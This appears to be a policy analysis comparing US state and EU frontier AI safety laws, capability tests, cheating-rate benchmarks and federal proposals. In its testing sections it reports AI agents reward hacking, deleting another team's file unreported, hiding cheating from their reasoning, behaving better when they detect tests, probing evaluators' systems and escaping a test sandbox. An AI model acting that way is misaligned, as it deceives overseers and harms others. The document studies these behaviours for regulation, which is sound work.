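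Company A could also have loosened its plan before releasing the model. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could raise its threshold on 1 March, release the model on 5 March, and publish and explain the change on 31 March, unless leaving the old version on its website in the meantime counted as a misleading statement, which the law forbids. Publicity may still discourage such changes, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the two versions.

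New York's amended law copies most of this text. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, rather than how the developer "approaches" it, as in California, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). New York also created a developer-funded office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can require more reporting, but the law does not mention a power to set a minimum level of safety.

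The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit. Large developers must hire an independent third party, which must see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't tie the pay to the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The table compares the three laws with the European rules. Most of the details on Europe come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

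| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or named by the EU's AI Office |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of covered models that sign the Code of Practice |
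| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who checks | Emergency services office and attorney general | Financial services department and attorney general | Yearly auditor, emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office, plus outside evaluators in some cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

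All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The fines in California and New York apply only to large developers, although smaller developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each frontier model they release.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Code covers the same main dangers as the state laws and adds large-scale harmful manipulation of people.

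### What the reports leave out

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, the state laws require it to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any outside involvement. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed.

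The definition of an incident is narrow, since three of its four categories require harm. A developer must report the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth category, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

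These incident rules would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone. Under the state laws, regulators therefore receive few reports of the near misses that the National Academies' committee suggested they track.

### Computing power as a proxy for ability

All four laws decide which models to cover partly by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter (a learned number in the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

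6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

just above the American threshold. Computing power is an input, like the fertilizer a farmer buys. It has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

Training compute is becoming a worse measure of a model's ability. If a better training method produced the same model with half the computing, the total would fall to 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and the state laws would no longer cover the model, even though its abilities were unchanged. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* gives two further reasons. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, to copy much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Newer models also do much of their computing when they answer a question,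 but the thresholds count only the computing used in training.

New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage. When California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that a law aimed at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous. The opening findings of SB 53 state that such models may need further legislation.

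The threshold may also come to cover far more models than intended. President Biden's administration introduced the 10²⁶ figure in 2023, before any model on the market had reached it. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, listed three models above the threshold in May 2026. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These counts depend partly on estimates, and the state laws do not require developers to publish how much computing they used, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a model is covered.

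European officials can change which models the strictest rules cover faster than American officials can. The AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new act of parliament. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

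Maldonado would replace the computing-power threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal agency would keep up to date. That definition would be closer to what the laws are meant to control, but it would make coverage depend on test results. A developer might not know its duties until it had trained the model, and it would have a reason to do badly on the tests. Computing power seems good enough for deciding which companies must write a plan, as long as officials can add the exceptions, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

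### Where the duties fall on the grid

The four laws combine several types of rule, though the safety framework is the core of each state law and of the Code.

| Duty | Where | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date | All three states and the EU Code | Management-based standard |
| Report incidents by a deadline | All four | Design standard |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Design standard |
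| Have outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions | EU Code | Design standard |
| Use listed security measures or equivalents | EU Code | Design standard with an equivalency clause |
| Assess and reduce serious risks | EU AI Act | Closest to a general duty |
| Keep risk below a level set by the government | None | Performance standard |

Most of the design standards prescribe office procedures. The main exception is security, where the Code lists specific protections for model weights, such as encrypting them in storage, and lets a developer substitute others that achieve the same aim. None of the laws prescribes how to make a model refuse to help with a weapon or how to keep it under human control, and no method for either is as well proven as a scrubber is at controlling pollution.

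The Code comes nearest to a performance standard. Developers that sign it must divide risks into tiers and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but each developer decides for itself which tiers are acceptable. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in the state laws define which disasters the plan must address, but they don't limit how likely such a disaster may be.

Lawmakers considered stricter rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*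 (2026). Her complaint resembles San Francisco's about its sewage permit. New York solved the problem by removing the required result rather than replacing it with a more specific one.

Lawmakers in two of the three states also removed outside evaluation requirements that they had added to drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Developers there need only disclose how they use outside evaluators. The European Code requires outside evaluation, but it exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe or who can't find qualified evaluators. Industry objected that even this requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the drafting of the Code's section on reducing risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

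Illinois kept its audit requirement despite similar objections. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported a complaint in committee that the bill would let a next-door neighbor serve as auditor. Amendments then required auditors to have relevant expertise, but TechNet, an industry association, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

That objection is stronger against an audit of safety than against the audit Illinois requires, which reviews whether developers comply with their own policies (Fortune, 2026). In the earlier example, an auditor could catch company A breaking its promise but would have no reason to fault company B, which kept its weaker promise. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. This takes judgment, but financial auditors make similar judgments every year.

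### The first year

SB 53's first year has produced little public evidence about whether the law works. Reports of incidents and of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency services office's first anonymized summary of incidents and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

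Outsiders can grade the plans that companies had already adopted voluntarily, and CSIS collected some of the results. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Another group scored companies on the safety commitments they had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, giving Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both groups chose their own criteria, so the grades don't show that anyone broke a law. But they suggest that requiring companies to follow their own plans could change behavior, since companies had been keeping their voluntary promises unevenly.

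### When planning rules work

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation is favored when results are hard to measure and when firms differ too much or change too quickly for one prescribed method. Frontier AI meets both conditions. The few companies that train the largest models work in broadly similar ways, but their technology changes faster than a legislature could revise a list of methods.

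The two conditions show only that the alternatives are worse. For planning rules to succeed, the government must also give firms a reason to plan honestly and to act on what they find. Coglianese and Lazer treat this as a decision in two stages. A firm first decides whether to make a plan, which costs it *C*. It then decides whether to carry the plan out, which brings a gain *M*, or a loss if *M* is negative. The government can impose an expected penalty *P₁* for not planning and *P₂* for planning but not acting, where "expected" means the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A firm that has made a plan will carry it out if

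*M* > −*P₂*,

that is, if carrying it out costs less than the expected penalty.

Sometimes *M* is positive, and the government only has to make firms look for improvements. Massachusetts relied on this when it required factories that use toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, without requiring them to follow the plans. A factory that discovers it is wasting solvent can save money by stopping. In one survey, about 80 percent of factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The factories reported this themselves, and the figure would include any that carried out only a few projects.

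Bennear later tested such laws more rigorously, using data on some 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare how toxic releases changed in the 14 states that required pollution-prevention plans and in states that did not. The laws reduced releases by roughly 30 percent, but the effect lasted only about six years. One likely explanation is that plants found the cheap improvements when they wrote their first plans and had fewer left to find later. The plants reported their own releases, and states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways, but this is still the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do.

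It transfers only partly to AI. A safer model may please customers, but holding back a profitable one or adding safeguards that make it less useful costs money, so *M* will often be negative. Suppose a developer's plan requires it to delay a release for a month, losing $5 million in profit. California's largest fine for a single violation is $1 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, the developer would save $4 million by violating its plan.

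A $1 million state fine is less than one day's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as large. The European maximum of 3 percent equals about eleven days' revenue for any company above that size. The state fines alone are too small to make a developer carry out an expensive plan, though prosecutors may be able to count several violations, and a company caught breaking its own safety plan could lose customers and staff.

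Forcing firms to carry out their plans can discourage them from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm with a 10 percent chance of finding a way to save $1 million, which makes the search worth $100,000 on average. If the firm also has a 10 percent chance of finding a problem that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, the search is worth minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not look. SB 53 requires large developers to plan, but they can choose tests that are unlikely to find anything they would have to act on.

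A regulator can counter this by punishing false data, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently. SB 53 does the first two. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, forbids retaliation against safety staff who report dangers, and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. New York dropped whistleblower protections from its bill before the final version. None of the three states requires anyone outside the company to repeat a developer's tests.

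American meat regulation shows what the third measure can add. Since 1996 each plant has had to identify the points in its process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and monitor it. A capability threshold in an AI developer's framework serves a similar purpose. But the Department of Agriculture also tests meat for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which gives it some check on whether a plant's plan is keeping bacteria out of the food. Every plant had inspectors, but government auditors found in 2002 that many of them lacked the expertise to judge the plans. California could have the same problem, since its AI reports go to an office that also deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

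### Who decides what is safe enough?

In a 2025 article, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argued for applying this approach to AI. They wrote that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed "guardrails", and that lawmakers should instead use a "leash", which lets a dog explore but keeps it close to its owner. Developers would have to study and manage the risks of their own systems as the technology changed, under continuing human oversight.

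Requiring developers to write and follow safety plans works only if someone oversees them. Under the state laws, the developer decides what counts as dangerous, designs the tests and chooses the safeguards. The government can punish a developer for breaking or misrepresenting its plan, but has no clear power to reject a plan for accepting too much risk. CSIS describes the measures that most of these laws share as the minimum that everyone involved could agree to.

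A defender of the laws can reply that a government able to set the right level of risk would not need a management-based standard. Officials may learn enough from plans, test summaries and incident reports to write stricter rules later, much as the EPA studied the best paper mills before it set limits for the rest. This is a good reason to begin with planning rules. But the EPA could measure each mill's discharge, while an AI regulator that compares published frameworks will learn much more about which precautions are common than about which ones work. Several proposals from 2026 would add binding minimum standards, which would require tests that officials could trust more than a developer's own account.

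## Testing AI models as a measure of their effects

A performance standard for frontier models would need a figure that officials could check, like the grams of nitrogen oxides a car emits per mile. The table shows the chain of causes from computing power to harm.

| Link | What a regulator could measure | How well anyone can measure it today |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Arithmetic operations in training | Well, if the developer reports them honestly |
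| Capability | Hard tasks the model completes; how much it helps a person do something dangerous | Fairly well for short tasks with checkable answers, poorly for long or open-ended ones |
| Behavior | Share of runs in which the model cheats or breaks a rule | Roughly, and mostly in artificial settings |
| Incident | Reports of models misbehaving in use | Poorly, because many cases go unreported |
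| Harm | Deaths, injuries and financial losses | Only afterward, and often without a clear link to one model |

Computing power correlates too weakly with danger to serve as a safety limit, so most testing measures capability, which is what a model can do, and behavior, which is what it tends to do. Two models may be equally capable of writing a computer virus, but one that refuses to write it behaves more safely than one that complies.

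### A capability threshold in practice

Anthropic's safety framework has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and automated tests covered narrower skills. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's decision rested mostly on the sessions with people. In those sessions, the model did not provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice.

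In the system card for Mythos 5.1 (the report a developer publishes about a new model), Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave Fable 5.1, the version for general release, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and allowed only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1.

The previous decision had also been close. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called its finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

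A car's exhaust can be measured against a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer, but experts can disagree about whether a model could replace a rare specialist. The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 gives such yes-or-no thresholds less weight and puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk evaluations for an earlier model. This approach suits the evidence better but makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rule.

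### Trials with people

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. One group works with the model and a control group works without it, and experts grade the results. The difference between the groups is the "uplift".

Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. One concerned virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biological scenario. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary, gives the average number of critical failures in the virology trial:

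| Help available | Critical failures |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model | 6.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

The group with Mythos Preview had 63 percent fewer critical failures than the group with only the internet. A regulator could in principle set a limit on this reduction, for example by requiring safeguards for any model that cuts critical failures by more than half.

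The figure is still a poor measure of danger. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, a group that averages four has still produced almost nothing that works, and going from four to zero would matter far more than going from twelve to four. A written protocol also doesn't show whether its writer has the skill to carry it out in a laboratory. The result also depends on the control group's tools. If ordinary search tools improve, the control group will make fewer mistakes and the measured uplift will shrink, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

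Uplift trials also need willing participants and expert graders, so a developer can't easily repeat one after every update to a model.

### Models that outgrow the tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems, measures a model's general ability by its "time horizon". It gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people ten hours.

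*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's tests of how well public models do work relevant to AI research. According to the report's full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

One reason is that a test can't measure a model's abilities precisely if the model fails very few of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. If a law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, the model might have been at less than a quarter of the limit or at almost three times the limit.

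By June, METR had a similar problem with Mythos 5. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic, and METR wanted more time, tests and information to improve it.

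When tests are no longer conclusive, evaluators rely more on information from the developer, which they may not be free to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but outsiders still can't check the conclusions against the redacted evidence.

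Harder tasks also tend to be harder to grade. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good. METR's November update included some tasks that people had to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

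A model's time horizon depends on how it is calculated. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would move to between 25.6 and 29.4 hours, above the hypothetical limit of 24, even though the model had not changed. New Zealand dairy farms similarly exceeded their nitrogen limits when a software update raised their estimated losses.

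The doubling time of horizons was much steadier, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore more useful for following a trend than for deciding whether one model has passed a threshold. Even the trend needs careful interpretation, because equal steps on the scale are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

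### Cheating rates as an emission figure

The share of runs in which a model misbehaves is the closest thing AI has to an emission figure. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing such rates for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures "reward hacking", which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. These are some of the results.

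| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan gives each model ordinary tasks to carry out as an agent that can take actions on a computer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in each scenario that involved cheating, then averages the 25 shares.

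Google's two models in the table differ almost eightfold, so developers may have considerable influence over the rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought the details of training mattered more. A limit on cheating would therefore not simply be a limit on capability.

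The averages leave out several things a regulator would want to know:

- **Severity.** Deleting another team's file counts the same as a harmless shortcut.
- **Volume.** A rate per run does not limit the total, just as a limit per unit of heat did not limit what American power plants emitted. If the rates held in ordinary use, a model that cheated in 4.1 percent of a million tasks would cheat 41,000 times, while one that cheated in 62.8 percent of 10,000 would cheat 6,280 times.
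- **Other dangers.** Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheated less.
- **Precision.** The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a regulator relying on its figures would want someone else to repeat some of the tests.

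A low rate per run can also hide a high risk from a determined attacker. Gray Swan estimates a 1.4 percent chance that a single attempt will break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed with probability

1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51.

Real attempts to bypass safeguards aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers can block suspicious accounts. A standard would still have to specify how many attempts the safeguards must withstand.

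### The same behavior can give different rates

A measured cheating rate also depends on how hard evaluators look for it. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, searched its logs with an AI tool and found models that had looked up solutions or exploited flaws in the grading. An earlier government audit of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of logs. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 exercises, audited each run, and reported cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs.

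Those two percentages have different bases. Models succeeded in 41.5 percent of Kouremetis's runs, so successful cheating occurred in about 15 percent of all runs (0.371 × 0.415). That is still about fifty times the share in the government audit, although the two audits also covered different models.

Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat also depended on the instructions. It fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when he listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. A legal test would have to fix both the instructions and the method of detecting cheating, as car regulators fix the driving cycle. Otherwise, a developer could choose the version that gave the lowest figure.

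Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, detects cheating more reliably by building opportunities to cheat into a task, so that software can automatically record when a model takes one. This works well for those opportunities, but models may also find unplanned ones.

### Rare failures need very many runs

A cheating rate of 10 percent shows up in a small test. The failures that worry regulators most are much rarer. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of runs and testers see no failure in *n* independent runs that represent its real use. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

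(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, and testers would need about 470,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

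Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would fail ten times a day, which might be acceptable if the failures deleted files but not if they helped someone make a biological weapon.

Testers may be able to afford 300,000 automated runs of short tasks, but not the work of checking them. AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand. If a reviewer took ten minutes per run, 300,000 runs would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software can flag suspicious runs, but testers then need to know how many failures it misses. Repeating one scenario thousands of times doesn't solve the problem either, because the formula applies only if the runs are as varied as real use.

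One partial solution is for testers to deliberately create conditions in which a model is likely to misbehave. They may then find a failure in a hundred runs that would take a million ordinary runs to find, and can ask the developer to fix it. But they won't know how often the failure happens in use, because the test runs aren't a representative sample.

### Tests and ordinary use

Even a very large sample can give misleading results if the test differs from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from METR's time horizons with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those of the tasks AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. The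 exact ratios mean little because the comparison combines different kinds of data, but the difference is large enough to matter.

Tests may also understate what a model can do, because users may give it tools its testers did not have or use far more computing power on a problem. A pre-release score therefore applies to the model together with the tools, instructions and safeguards used in that test.

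Developers can also train toward a test. Suppose a model cheats in 20 percent of runs in 25 published scenarios, and the developer trains on those scenarios until the rate falls to 1 percent. A model that has learned not to cheat will also do well in new scenarios, but one that has only learned what to do in these 25 may still cheat in 18 percent of new ones. The published score would be 1 percent in either case. Kouremetis saw a small version of this when his stricter instructions led models to search the web less and probe the testing system more.

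Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program a defeat device to detect laboratory tests, but an AI model may recognize a test from what it has learned about AI testing and from details that look artificial. Researchers have found that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they suspect a test. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast on models that game benchmarks, lists an Anthropic investigation of this "evaluation awareness" in a web research test.

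Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it doesn't. If it detects nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 percent. Running more tests would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't reveal the 1 percent rate. If the model detected every test, 300,000 runs without misbehavior would show only that it behaves well when tested.

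Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. In some tests, the developer or evaluator asks a model to hack a simulated system, and the model may treat breaking the rules as part of the exercise, although it would behave better when working for a customer. The rate of misbehavior in a test, whether high or low, does not necessarily match the rate in ordinary use.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to measure, because an AI agent, unlike a car in an emission test, can act outside the test environment. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In August, Scientific American covered a British safety evaluation in which agents took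 unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

### Hidden tests and checks after release

Evaluators can make it harder to train toward a test by keeping the questions secret, as Gray Swan does to keep them out of training data. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair, which matters more if failing the test can keep a product off the market. A regulator could let independent experts inspect the questions in confidence, and could replace some of them each year. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested.

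Monitoring a model in use avoids that problem and gives a much larger sample. A model that handles a million tasks a day completes 300,000 in about seven hours. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 task in 100,000, and monitoring software catches every case but raises a false alarm on 1 task in 1,000. Among 300,000 tasks, the software would flag about 3 real cases and 300 false ones. Reviewing all 303 at ten minutes each would take about 50 hours.

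No monitor catches every case. AISI used an AI system to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. It also found that asking the model is not a reliable check, because models often failed to admit attempts to cheat and said their actions were wrong less than half the time. They often left the cheating out of their written reasoning too. In one case, the task was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. A security alert caught that attempt.

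Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, since customers may not want a developer, let alone a government, to read their work. The developer would usually hold the records, so officials would need a way to check them, much as Florida's officials share water samples with the farmers who collect them. Nobody can monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines.

Incident reports can reveal problems that neither testers nor monitoring software were looking for. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, but the project says it has not verified the events. The classifier labeled 6 percent of the complaints as reward hacking and 43 percent as "overeagerness". A regulator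 that limited only reward hacking might therefore miss much of what users complain about.

The number of complaints can't show how often AI agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed. If complaints double in a year while use triples, the agents have become more reliable per task, unless users have also become less willing to complain. A law requiring companies to report both incidents and the number of tasks would help, though companies would have a reason to overlook borderline cases.

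Researchers also study a model's internal calculations, partly to find out whether it treats a task as a test or conceals what it is doing. If this worked reliably, it would address test recognition more directly than a larger sample could. But regulators have no accepted internal measurement on which to set a limit. London's High Court found that analyzing engine software usually couldn't prove that a setting had weakened a car's emission controls, even though engineers had written that software line by line. AI models are probably harder to analyze, because nobody writes their billions of numbers by hand.

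### Certification before release or evaluation in use

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that regulators should rely less on tests before release. His Fortune article, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), points out that everyone is capable of crime, yet the law punishes acts and assigns liability for harm. A regulator who certifies a model in advance would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. He wants independent evaluators to assess models continuously in real use, with tests before release as a baseline.

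Stoica also proposes that regulators target demonstrable harms and scale a company's duties to the impact and independence of its systems. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly would get legal protection, which could encourage them to report the near misses they now have reason to hide. He has a business interest in the subject, since he co-founded and chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models.

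The argument works well for harms that are frequent, visible and repairable. If an agent starts deleting customers' files, monitors can spot it and the developer can withdraw or correct the model. European car regulation improved similarly when officials kept the test before sale and added road tests and checks on cars already in use.

Monitoring after release works less well when the harm could be catastrophic. Governments ban people from keeping nerve gas rather than waiting for them to misuse it, and the first misuse of a sufficiently dangerous model may also be catastrophic. The comparison with people also overlooks scale, because a dangerous flaw in one model is present in every copy. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back after an incident. An imperfect test before release is still worth having for models this dangerous, because monitoring would start too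 late.

For less extreme dangers, a developer could release a model in stages. It might begin with a thousand vetted users, monitor them, and widen access only if the rate of serious failures stayed below a set level. If those users gave the model 300,000 varied tasks with no serious failure, the developer could claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 for users like them. It would need new evidence before claiming the same for the public, which includes people trying to misuse the model.

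## Proposals for binding AI safety standards in the United States

Under the state laws, each AI developer decides how much risk is acceptable. In 2026, members of Congress, an advocacy group and the head of Anthropic proposed that the federal government take over at least part of that decision. Congress had passed none of their proposals by early December.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August, criticizes the Trump administration for regularly preventing model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A law could therefore also benefit developers by giving them written criteria and a way to challenge a decision.

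The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Methods prescribed | Result demanded | Who sets the standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, for what a framework must contain | Licensed private verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act, outline and draft | Safety framework, incident reports, evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, not yet written | Federal government | Government evaluators |
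| Senate draft | Design aimed at preventing catastrophes | No release that the government judges unsafe | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation |
| ARI blueprint | Safety framework, reports on automated research | Thresholds at least as strict as a federal minimum | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers |
| Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period | No numerical limit on risk | Congress | Outside testers and embedded evaluators |

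### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill grew out of a draft they had released in June. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on that draft, called it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill because it did not prevent a company from releasing a model that had done badly in an audit.

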